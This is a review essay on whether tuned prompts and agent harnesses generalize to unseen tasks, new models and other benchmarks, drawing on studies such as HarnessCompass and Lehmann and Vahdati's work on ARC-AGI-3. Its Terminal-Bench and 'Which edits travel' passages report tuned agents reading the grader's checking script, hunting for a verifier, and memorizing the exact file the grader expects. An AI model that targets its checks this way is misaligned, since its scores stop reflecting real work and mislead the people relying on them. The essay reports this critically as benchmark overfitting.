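"Coin flip" is a slightly misleading name for this because the 49% combines two different situations. On HelpSteer2, every method raised the average score, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs there beat the untuned prompt, as the averages suggest, then about 65% of the runs on the other three benchmarks fell below it. Those losses were small. The average change was −0.2 points on Feedback-Bench and XSum and −0.8 on WildBench, where one method accounts for most of the drop. Tuning seems to have brought no gain on these three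 benchmarks, but there is little sign that it did harm.

Zhang and colleagues think the answer format explains the difference. HelpSteer2 requires the model to rate a response against a rubric and return the ratings as JSON. Haiku can do this, but it writes prose by default. A tuned prompt can fix that with a sentence or two, and all the methods that scored about 74 or more produced the same fix. The other three benchmarks accept free text, which Haiku already writes well, so tuning had little to improve. With only 20 questions, it was also hard for the optimizers to distinguish better prompts from ones that scored well by chance.

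They propose a quick check based on this. A developer writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, scores them on 20 questions, and goes ahead with tuning only if the best candidate beats the untuned prompt by more than two points. I'm not convinced by the check. It separates one success from three failures, but those are the same results that suggested it, and the best of 20 prompts could easily lead by two points on 20 questions through luck alone. The explanation is plausible, but it also rests on one benchmark, and the pattern reversed on Nova Lite.

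Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) provide better support in *RLPE*, where they ran GEPA as a baseline for their own method. They chose benchmarks on which their main model, gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort, does much better when it reasons for longer, so the model had an ability that it didn't use by default. On JustLogic, which asks whether a statement follows from a set of premises, GEPA raised accuracy from 48% to 66%. On PlanBench, which asks for the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks, GEPA raised accuracy from about 5% to 51%. Gains that large on held-out questions can't be selection bias, but they aren't typical, because Singhal and colleagues picked benchmarks where a prompt had room to help.

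Tuning a prompt can also lower scores on new questions of the same kind, though this is rarer. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for eight models on 559 chess puzzles and tested them on another 559. Four models improved significantly with at least one of six optimizers. The best result was Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's rise from 26.3% to 33.9%. But the BootstrapFewShot optimizer lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%, a drop far larger than the variation between runs.

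BootstrapFewShot adds the model's own successful attempts to the prompt as worked examples. A similar method, BootstrapRandomSearch, also compares different sets of examples, like the DSPy search that Kapoor and colleagues ran. In all three runs on Luna, BootstrapRandomSearch found nothing better than the original prompt, so it returned the original. Developers can avoid this kind of loss by comparing the tuned prompt with the old one on enough tasks.

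Results from forecasting are just as mixed. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, tuned prompts for predicting real events. With GPT-4.1, the best tuned prompt scored 21.5, compared with 15.0 for the control. With DeepSeek-R1, the two tuned prompts scored 16.3 and 18.1, below the control's 20.3. The margins of error were roughly four to seven points, so neither result is conclusive.

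### New tasks

Liu and colleagues moved tuned prompts between four benchmarks, keeping the model (Qwen3-8B) the same. The benchmarks were HotPotQA; IFBench, which sets constraints that a program can check; HoVer, which involves judging whether the evidence supports a claim; and PUPA, which involves removing private details from a request. They tuned the prompts with variants of GEPA that replace some or all of the scoring with Qwen3-8B's own judgement of which answer is better.

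| Prompt tuned on | HotPotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 80.3 | 81.1 | 10.0 | 46.6 |
| IFBench | 6.4 | 86.7 | 12.0 | 52.5 |
| HoVer | 4.4 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 3.4 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary GEPA, tuned on the test benchmark | 77.0 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 62.1 |

The table has no row for an untuned prompt, so it can't show that the moved prompts did harm. But scores of 3% to 12% are so low that the prompts almost certainly did. HoVer asks the model to classify a claim, so even guessing would get some answers right. A score of zero suggests that the grader couldn't parse the answers, so bad reasoning is probably not the cause. Liu and colleagues also had to combine instructions written for separate steps into one prompt. The test is harsh, since no developer would knowingly use a prompt about redacting private details to check facts. The exception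 is IFBench, where most of the moved prompts did well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lenient grader.

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it also reports how generic prompts score. It searched for prompts unrelated to the task. A generator model proposed 24 prompts based on themes such as a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the benchmark. The search kept the best five, had the generator vary them, and repeated this for three rounds. On Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for prompts from an optimizer that could describe the task.

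The prompts found for OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, were then tested on other benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, MedQA uses medical exam questions, and MuSR tests reasoning about stories. The second column gives the range for seven generic prompts, such as one asking the model to think step by step.

| Test questions | Generic prompts | Prompt from GSM8K | Prompt from MATH500 | Prompt from MedQA |
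|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 to 77.0 | 89.7 | 84.8 | 14.2 |
| MATH500 | 13.0 to 29.0 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 13.3 |
| MedQA | 34.8 to 42.3 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| MuSR | 42.0 to 56.0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 50.7 |

Batorski and colleagues conclude that the prompts generally transfer poorly, except between the two mathematics benchmarks. This is true when the transferred prompts are compared with prompts tuned for the target benchmark, but the results are more mixed when they are compared with the seven generic prompts. The mathematics prompts beat all seven on the other mathematics benchmark, and the GSM8K prompt also beats them on MuSR. Most of the other transferred prompts score within the generic range or just above it, so they lose their gains from tuning but do no harm. Only the MedQA prompt is clearly harmful, scoring 14% on GSM8K, where the worst generic prompt scores 45%. MedQA is multiple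 choice, so its prompt may lead the model to answer with a letter when GSM8K requires a number.

The same researchers also ran the search on a mixture of all seven benchmarks to produce a single prompt. On Qwen3.5-27B, that prompt averaged 73.3%, matching the seven specialized prompts. On the three smaller models, it averaged about two to four points less than they did. This shows that a developer can often avoid a narrow prompt by tuning on varied tasks, but it doesn't test new kinds of task, because all seven benchmarks were in the mixture.

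The chess study has the experiment closest to the practical question, because solving puzzles is supposed to be a sign of playing well. Lesort and colleagues took the three strongest models that had improved on puzzles and had them play Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human, from ten standard starting positions. Each game lasted at most ten moves by the model. They measured each move's regret, which is how much worse it was than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn.

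Mean regret fell slightly for all three models, but none of the falls was statistically significant. Flash Lite, whose puzzle score had risen by more than seven points, went from 56.0 to 52.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro was checkmated in 6 of 30 games, down from 9, and Qwen3.8 27B in 9, down from 14. Flash Lite was never checkmated. If anything, these results suggest a small benefit, and they don't support the claim that tuning made play worse. However, a test of 30 short games per prompt could easily miss a modest effect in either direction.

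### New models

A developer who replaces the model behind an agent usually keeps the old prompt. The gain from tuning that prompt can disappear with the new model, even if the tasks stay the same.

Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt for each of seven models and tried it on seven other models. Of the 49 pairings, 31 improved on the new model's untuned score, 16 got worse and two didn't change. A large gain on the original model didn't predict how well a prompt would work on others. The prompt for Flash Lite, which had gained the most, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a weak model that only picks from a list of legal moves, improved all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. These figures are probably a little too high, since Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its score on the same test puzzles. The pairings also share prompts and baselines,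 so they provide much less evidence than 49 independent tests would.

Liu and colleagues moved four prompts from Qwen3-8B to Gemma-4, gpt-oss-20b and a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering. Compared with a prompt that GEPA had tuned for the new model, the moved prompt did better in four of the twelve cases, equally well in one and worse in seven. The differences ranged from 25 points better to 42 points worse, and averaged about eight points worse. The test sets had only 30 to 50 questions. Liu and colleagues describe their prompts as portable between models, which seems too generous given these results. They didn't run the untuned prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the moved prompts were better than untuned ones.

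Singhal and colleagues tried to transfer the skill of writing prompts instead of the prompts themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train a small "advisor" model, which reads ten records of another model's attempts and then writes a prompt for it. The reward was the other model's accuracy with that prompt. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the advisor's prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 16.8 points.

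The advisors' skill partly carried over to a new task and to new models. On JustLogic, which none of the advisors had seen in training, their prompts scored 53% to 54%, compared with 50% for prompts from the untrained advisor and 48% for the untuned prompt. GEPA, which could tune on JustLogic directly, reached 66%. When an advisor trained with gpt-oss-20b wrote Enigmata prompts for other models, the larger gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points and GPT-5 nano gained 1.2. Three others lost between 1.7 and 3.4 points on average, even though the advisor had read ten examples of each model's own failed attempts.

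Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tuned prompt goes out of date sooner than the model it was written for, and that developers should retest after every update. They suspect the problem will grow, because newer models increasingly do by default what earlier models had to be prompted to do.

### An agent on Terminal-Bench

Results from single questions may not hold for agents. An agent rereads its prompt at every step, so a bad instruction can cause an error at any of them. But an agent also sees error messages and can recover from a mistake, which a model that replies only once cannot do.

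*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* tests prompt tuning on long tasks. It uses 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 to tune an agent built on GPT-5.5, with a budget of 200 rollouts. The study compares three optimizers. GEPA could change only the system prompt. Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, could rewrite the harness code. RELAI-VCL could change both, but rejected any edit that broke a task the agent could already solve. The study ran each agent twice on every task, including ten more hard tasks not used in the tuning. It reports scores for the first 12 tasks and for all 22, and subtracting one from the other gives the results on the ten new tasks.

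| Agent | Successes on 12 development tasks (24 trials) | Successes on 10 new tasks (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

The study describes GEPA's result as negative transfer. Success on the new tasks fell from 50% to 35%, which looks much worse than the two-point difference across all 22 tasks. But that drop is only three trials out of 20, about one standard error, so chance could easily account for it. GEPA gained only two trials out of 24 on the development tasks, so it isn't clear that there was a real gain to lose. The Meta-Harness row also suggests a lot of noise, since its edits brought one extra success on the tasks that guided them and four on tasks the optimizer had never seen.

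The comparison between optimizers also needs some caution, because the study comes from RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL. After a second round of tuning on all 22 tasks, GEPA reached 32 successes out of 44, close to RELAI-VCL's 34, while Meta-Harness fell to 26. Those scores no longer measure transfer, because every task had been used for tuning.

The text of GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its score. Each of its three lessons is headed with the name of a development task. One is about setting up a web server for Git, a tool for managing code, and gives the exact folder and file that the grader looked for. The second round added two more such lessons, and the prompt grew to 195 lines. On a new task such as assembling DNA sequences, the agent still has to read the web server lesson, which can't help it.

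### Which edits travel

Instructions about answer format seem to help on new tasks only when those tasks need the same format. A request for JSON ratings will help on any new batch of HelpSteer2 questions, which is why Zhang and colleagues saw consistent gains on held-out data. If the next task needs a different format, the same instruction can ruin every answer, which is probably what happened to many of the prompts that Liu and colleagues moved to other tasks. A developer can easily avoid the problem by putting the format in the task description instead of the agent's permanent prompt.

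Instructions to work more carefully ought to transfer better to new tasks, since they don't mention the original task. One prompt written by an advisor in Singhal and colleagues' study contains instructions not to guess, to include every intermediate step and to check at the end. Such instructions seem to help a model that stops thinking too early, like gpt-oss-20b at low effort, but add little for one that already reasons at length. That would fit the small loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a large thinking budget, but it doesn't explain the losses for models that ran at low effort.

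Worked examples may be among the prompt edits that transfer worst. In the chess study, all four optimizers that significantly improved Flash Lite can put worked examples in the prompt, and examples made up 78% of the length of the best one's prompts. Flash Lite's prompt then did badly on most other models. BootstrapFewShot, which adds only examples, had the largest average loss of the six optimizers. GEPA wrote mostly chess advice and raised the average score of six of the eight models it tuned. This pattern comes from one study, and nobody tested separately how well the examples and the advice transfer.

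Developers can't always tell why a prompt works by reading it, even when its instructions look sensible. Batorski and colleagues replaced their irrelevant prompts with near-gibberish, keeping only enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with the near-gibberish, 54% with the irrelevant prompts and 41% with the best generic prompt.

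Some prompt edits are useful across a benchmark but useless outside it. GEPA's lesson on the web server begins with an instruction to read the script that will check the agent's work. Similarly, the agent tuned by RELAI-VCL is built to search for a verifier before it finishes and try to work out what will be checked. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* counts this as a generic improvement because it names no particular task. It could well help on any Terminal-Bench task where the agent can reach such a script, and so would raise scores on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. It would not help with an analyst's question about swimming pools and house prices, which has no such script.

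## Experiments that tune the whole harness and test on unseen tasks from the same benchmark

An optimizer that can rewrite the whole harness can help an agent in more ways than one that can change only the prompt. It can add a tool, change what the agent remembers between steps, or make the agent run a check before it finishes. It can also make more kinds of changes that help only on the development tasks. The simplest way to check for this is to tune on part of a benchmark and compare the tuned and untuned agents on the rest. This is an easy test of transfer, because the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

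### Twenty-seven harnesses for puzzle games

Lehmann and Vahdati, who proposed the adaptation gap, measured it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover by trial what its moves do and what completes a level. A completed level earns about $100(b/a)^2$ points, where $b$ is the number of actions in a human baseline and $a$ is the number the agent took, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human earns about 25. Uncompleted levels earn nothing, later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game runs from 0 to 100.

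A model built a harness from a nearly empty folder, with no human writing or editing, and ran it on five development games. It then revised the harness twice, each time after receiving its own code and the scores, costs and full records of play. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort went through this process three times each, which produced 27 independent lineages of three harnesses. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all 81 harnesses on the five development games and 20 held-out games, for 2,025 evaluations.

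| Games | Mean score before revision | After two revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 development games | 26.13 | 34.55 | +8.42 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.54 | 27.34 | +2.80 |

About a third of the development gain carried over. The 95% interval for the held-out change runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average could be a useful gain, no change or a small loss. The adaptation gap of 5.62 points is clearer, because its interval, 1.78 to 9.77, excludes zero. But leaving out one of the five games reduces the gap to 3.02, so its size depends a good deal on which games the model tuned on.

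The gap probably arose because some of the changes suited the five development games but not the other 20. It can't come from choosing a revision that scored well by luck, because Lehmann and Vahdati always scored the second revision, however it had done on the development games.

### Telling harm from noise

The held-out score fell in 12 of the 27 lineages. To see how much of this could be chance, Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the held-out games. Its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 3.99. When two harnesses are compared, both scores vary this way, so a difference of five or six points could easily be chance. The score fell by more than five points in only three lineages, all built by GPT-5.6 Sol.

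They then chose one of those three, along with a lineage that had gained a lot, and ran the first and last harnesses of each three more times. The loss was 16.6 points (interval 5.0 to 28.2) and the gain was 30.8. Because these were fresh runs, the loss isn't just an unlucky score picked out afterwards. The strong claim is therefore true of at least one harness, whose revisions made the agent worse at games it hadn't seen. But the same model at the same reasoning effort produced both the loss and the gain, so a developer could not have predicted which to expect from the model alone.

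The study is too small to estimate the average change precisely. It had an 80% chance of detecting a mean change of about 6.5 points. Detecting a three-point change would take about 126 lineages and cost roughly $85,000.

Another of the large losses doesn't look like overfitting, because the development score also fell, from 37.11 to 31.73, when the held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. A developer who compared the development scores would have kept the old harness. The instructions asked the model to weigh score against the cost of running the agent. The revisions in this lineage replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls that carried only a short notebook, and cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18.

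The models were free to leave the harness alone, but each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if a developer had kept whichever of the three harnesses in each lineage scored best on the development games. Under this rule, the average held-out gain would have risen from 2.80 to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68), and the number of lineages that ended up worse would have fallen from 12 to 5. The developer would have kept the original harness in nine lineages.

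They thought of this rule after seeing the held-out scores, so it still needs a test on new data. Its advantage over always using the last revision is only 1.72 points, which shrinks when fewer development games are used to choose the revision and disappears with only one. Still, the rule is an easy precaution that ought to catch revisions that do badly everywhere, like the cost-cutting one.

### Terminal-Bench with some tasks held back

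Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object to tuning and testing on the same Terminal-Bench tasks, which Lee and colleagues did with Meta-Harness. They instead split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. They tuned the harness with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which one model summarizes why runs failed and another edits the harness. The starting harness gave the agent a single tool, a command line.

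| Model | Untuned, 34 test tasks | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |

Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 trials, so the changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to about one success. A test this small could easily miss a real gain or loss of five points for any one model.

Wang and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their explanation of the result, which is that the harnesses severely overfit and are full of shortcuts that work only on the tasks used for tuning. When they tuned and tested on all 89 tasks, the average single-attempt success rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there were only about two points to lose when the tasks changed. AHE may have found few changes worth making, either for the tuning tasks or for new ones.

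### Spending the same money on more attempts

Tuning a harness involves running the agent on the same tasks repeatedly, and an agent that gets several tries will solve more tasks even if the harness stays the same. Wang and colleagues therefore gave every method five attempts per task on the full benchmark. In one version, the methods had no access to the grader's tests, so the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, the tests showed which attempts had succeeded. The figures are averages over the three models.

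| Method | Without tests | With tests: solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, untuned harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness tuned across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both versions of the experiment, tuning one harness across all tasks did worse than retrying the tasks. In the version without tests, tuning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7% on the same tasks used for tuning. Noise could explain some of that drop, but an optimizer with no reliable sign of success could also plausibly keep a harmful edit.

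The comparison is a fair response to papers that present repeated attempts as better harness design, but it is a less complete guide for someone deploying an agent. Tuning is a one-time expense, while making five attempts multiplies the cost of every future task by five. The figures with tests also depend on a grader that can identify the right answer. For the question about swimming pools and house prices, an analyst might get five estimates and have no way to check which is correct. The 72.3% result, where the model chose among its own attempts, is closer to that situation.

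### Rewriting the harness during a game

Wang and colleagues got much better results on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, they started from a simplified version of VISTA, a strong harness that people had designed for these games, and let the agent rewrite its memory, tools and instructions as it played. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 77.5, compared with 43.3 when the agent could change only how it played. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agents wrote small tools, such as one that lists what changed between two frames. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

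These gains show that a harness can matter a great deal when a task is long and gives frequent feedback, but they don't show transfer, because the agent rewrote the harness for the same game on which it was scored. Terra's results were very different in Lehmann and Vahdati's study, where it had to build a harness from scratch. Its three harnesses began with held-out scores between 3 and 5, and all fell to about 1 or below after two revisions. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but Terra had a much better starting point with VISTA, and its harness didn't have to work on a different game.

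Wang and colleagues suggest that the results on Terminal-Bench were poor because strong models already solve most of the tasks and may need no harness beyond a command line.

### Less to gain from a better starting point

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether good agents still have much to gain from tuning. Five models acted as optimizers on four benchmarks, each using three different coding tools, for a total of 15 optimizer set-ups. An optimizer could read full records of the agent's runs on development tasks, but it received only an overall score on a separate validation set and had no access to the test tasks. Across the main experiment's 180 runs, the average gain on test tasks was positive for every set-up on every benchmark. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about business documents, the best set-up raised the agent's score from 34% to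 about 78%.

They repeated the experiment on two of the benchmarks with starting harnesses of different quality. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant. A "stub" is a skeleton that can't solve any task.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Test score before tuning | Average gain, in points | Gain as a share of earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub | 0.0% | 31.0 | 31.0% |
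| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 8.6 | 16.3% |
| GAIA | Research agent | 59.6% | 0.9 | 2.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub | 0.0% | 30.9 | 30.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command-line loop | 24.1% | 10.0 | 13.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 1.2 | 1.9% |

A better agent has fewer failures left to fix, so the gain in points was bound to shrink. The last column adjusts for this, and its figures shrink too. This is partly because a better agent has more successes for tuning to break. But that probably doesn't explain the whole decline. If tuning fixed the same share of failures as it did from the stub, it would have to break about half of all successes to produce the Terminal-Bench figures. Mature harnesses probably already contain most of the easy improvements.

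GAIA's research agent was the strongest before tuning, and five of the 15 optimizer set-ups made it worse on average, by up to about 3.6 points. All 15 results are compared with the same single measurement of the untuned agent, so an error in it would shift them all in the same direction. Even so, the risk of making a good agent worse by tuning it is worth taking seriously.

A weak harness can still trail a good one after a lot of tuning. Xia and colleagues point out that the tuned version of a simple harness in this benchmark scored lower than OpenCode, an established coding agent. On Terminal-Bench, the best optimizer set-up raised the simple harness from 24% to about 45%, while the standard release of OpenCode scored 61% with the same model. This also suggests that a command line alone is not enough for Terminal-Bench, at least with the cheaper model that Ursekar and colleagues used.

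The gains also depended on the model. Ursekar and colleagues ran the tuned harnesses on two models not used in the tuning. Only part of the gain remained on every benchmark except GAIA, where the untuned harness is a stub that fails with any model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark, harnesses from one set-up closed 35% of the gap to a perfect score with the original model and 5% with one of the new models. With the other new model, they did worse than the untuned harness.

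### Choosing when to stop

When an optimizer produces many harnesses, the validation score used to choose among them is usually too high for the one chosen. In 115 of the 162 HarnessOpt-Bench runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard and selection had no effect, this should have happened in about half the runs. Ursekar and colleagues note that the test tasks may be harder, so the count alone doesn't measure overfitting.

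More rounds of tuning can also undo earlier progress. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents through long sequences of updates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, and found that a harness that was useful midway through a sequence could perform much worse after later updates. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a SEAGym schedule that completed 39 of 40 planned updates, which means little more than that the new code ran, while success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

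In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with simulated robots. They tuned on half of the tasks in EmbodiedBench for ten rounds and accepted a new harness only if it scored higher on that half. In several runs, the score on the tuning half held steady or rose in later rounds, while success on the held-out half levelled off or fell. Their acceptance rule was much like the one that helped in Lehmann and Vahdati's data, so a rule of this kind can't prevent every bad edit.

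With EMHO and the larger of two models, the held-out success rate rose from 66.0% to 75.3% on navigation and from 26.4% to 39.4% on handling objects. These are the best held-out scores from any round, and a developer who chose a round by its score on the tuning half might have picked a different one. Lee, Kim and colleagues say the figures summarize what the search produced and are not estimates of how well a chosen harness would generalize. Even if no revision had any effect, the best of eleven scores would tend to be higher than the first.

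They also describe an edit that helped a robot on short routes but hurt it on a long one. The edit told the robot to step sideways after an obstacle blocked it or when it kept approaching the same spot. On the long route, this rule fired repeatedly and sent the robot into nearby obstacles. EMHO-Merge, a version of their method, compares the runs an edit fixed with the runs it broke and tries to narrow when the edit applies. In this case, it limited the sidestep to times when something was in the way.

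### HarnessCompass

In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a harness can improve on unseen tasks. They tuned on 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. Their system, HarnessCompass, differs from AHE in three ways.

- A "generalization gate" bans edits that mention a particular task, test or piece of the project's code. Every piece of advice has to come with a condition that the agent can check on a task it has never seen.
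- After a failure, the agent reports what it found difficult about the harness, once before learning the result and once after. The system discards complaints that the record of the run doesn't support.
- In each round, the optimizer makes one version with changes to the code and another with changes to the written guidance. It takes the better version and adds only those edits from the other that seem useful and don't conflict.

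HarnessCompass updates its harness only when a new version beats the current one on the 50 development tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added HarnessCompass's parts one at a time and compared the results with AHE's, using GPT-5.4 throughout.

| Harness | 50 development tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Development gain | Transfer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 54.0% | 51.6% | | | |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% | 9.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
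| Gate only | 62.0% | 58.4% | 8.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Gate and agent reports | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% | 12.0 | 8.8 | 3.2 |

The 8.8-point gain on 450 tasks is too large to be noise. The gate alone also produced more than twice AHE's transfer with a slightly smaller development gain, as one would expect if it blocked edits that fit only the development tasks. Adding the agent's reports then raised the development score by four points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6. The last two harnesses have identical development scores, so a developer with only those 50 tasks could not have known that one solves about 21 more of the held-out tasks.

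Each row describes one tuned harness, though, and Lehmann and Vahdati's lineages show how much results can vary when the same process is repeated. The differences between the rows might change in a second attempt.

The tuned harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, although that model was not used in the tuning.

### Why HarnessCompass gained and AHE on Terminal-Bench did not

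The starting harness can't explain the difference, since both studies began with a short prompt and a command line. But GPT-5.4 had more room to improve in the study by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who turned off its extended reasoning. It solved 51.6% of their held-out tasks before tuning. Wang and colleagues set it to high reasoning effort, and it solved 72.1% of theirs. A model that reasons at length may already check its work in ways that a harness would otherwise have to enforce.

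Suppose HarnessCompass fixed 25% of failures and broke 6.4% of successes, which would produce its 8.8-point gain from a starting success rate of 51.6%. From 72.1%, the same rates would produce a gain of only 2.4 points, probably too small to detect with 34 tasks. From Sonnet's 70.2%, the gain would be 3.0 points, close to the 3.4 that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured. Other rates would fit the 8.8-point gain equally well, so this only illustrates how much the room for improvement could matter.

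The edit rules probably also mattered. AHE and HarnessCompass started from the same harness and used the same model and the same 50 tasks, but AHE's gain on held-out tasks was only about a third of HarnessCompass's. This is the best-controlled comparison available, although it comes from HarnessCompass's own developers.

The held-out tasks were also fairly close to the development tasks. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 projects, and 231 of its 500 tasks come from the web framework Django. The gate prevents the optimizer from naming parts of Django, but general habits that suit Django can still pass it. Django accounts for about half of the overall gain, roughly its share of the tasks, and success rates rose more on some other projects. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, the rate rose from 35.2% to 58.0%. The gain therefore extended beyond Django, but the experiment did not test any project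 from outside the benchmark.

*DarwinX* (2026) also reports a positive result. It tuned a harness on 94 command-line tasks, then froze it and tested it on 41 others. With each of two models, the tuned harness solved three more tasks than the starting harness. This is weak support because the agent attempted each task only once, but the test scores could not have influenced the choice of harness.

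*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an experiment where the held-out tasks were less alike. An optimizer spent four rounds improving the Claude Code harness on three tasks about making computer systems run faster. The gain was largest on those three tasks, smaller on other tasks of the same kind, and unclear on unrelated kinds of research task. The study suggests that more varied development tasks might help. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes that approach. It draws every batch of development tasks from five benchmarks, so the optimizer can detect immediately whether an edit that helps with one kind of work interferes with another.

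## Experiments that move a tuned harness to a different benchmark

A held-out split changes the tasks but keeps almost everything else the same. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested HarnessCompass on 450 unseen problems, the problems came from the same 12 software projects as the development tasks and had the same format and kind of grader. All of this can change on a different benchmark. One benchmark may require a missing piece of a C program and another a complete web application. An agent tuned on the pool question might learn to finish with a single number, because the grader checks for one. That answer would fail on a benchmark that requires a written report, even if the number were right.

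Few tests of this kind exist, and most were run by researchers proposing a remedy for overfitting. They usually ran the rival methods themselves and had less reason to get good results from those than from their own. Nearly all the tasks involve writing code, so even these tests are easier than moving a harness from a coding benchmark to real data analysis.

### From SWE-bench Pro to DeepSWE

Xia and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments to test their own method, TransHarness. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming jobs in real software projects, and ran an untuned agent on each three times. The agent combined the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Mini-SWE, a lightweight harness. They used four methods to tune the harness from those 300 runs, then froze each tuned harness and ran it three times on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE v1.1, another benchmark of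 software projects.

They also measured how different the two sets of tasks were. They sorted the tasks into categories and calculated

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|p(z) - q(z)\right|,$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the shares of category $z$ in the two sets. $D$ is 0 if the mix is identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common. When they split DeepSWE at random, the two parts differed by 0.13 on average in the purpose of the software. The SWE-bench Pro tasks differed from DeepSWE by 0.70. Most of them concern features of finished products, while two thirds of DeepSWE concerns tools for programmers, and the two sets share no projects. Tests of the code decide success on both benchmarks, though, so the grading changed much less than the subject matter.

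| Harness | Success on DeepSWE | Change | Rescues, share of all runs | Breakages, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 73.2% | | | |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | −4.1 | 12.7% | 16.8% |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | +0.3 | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| RRSI | 73.5% | +0.3 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | +3.2 | 13.0% | 9.7% |

The four harnesses rescued similar numbers of runs, so most of the difference between them comes from breakages. Out of 339 runs, TransHarness rescued 44 and broke 33, while Meta-Harness rescued 43 and broke 57. Self-Harness and RRSI each ended with one more success than the untuned agent. The break-even condition implies that breakages matter a great deal when the untuned agent is this good.

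Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks used for development and lost points on new ones, but this is only weak evidence for the strong claim. The 95% interval for TransHarness's gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points, and an equally wide interval around Meta-Harness's loss would also include zero. TransHarness's gain was 6.2 points in one round of testing, 3.5 in another and zero in the third.

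The rival methods also had little chance to do well. Meta-Harness normally tests about 60 harnesses, but here it produced one. None of RRSI's candidates met its strict rule for accepting changes, so a developer using RRSI as intended would have kept the untuned harness. Xia and colleagues instead tested the candidate that scored best on the source tasks. The table is therefore better evidence about these four harnesses than about the methods that produced them.

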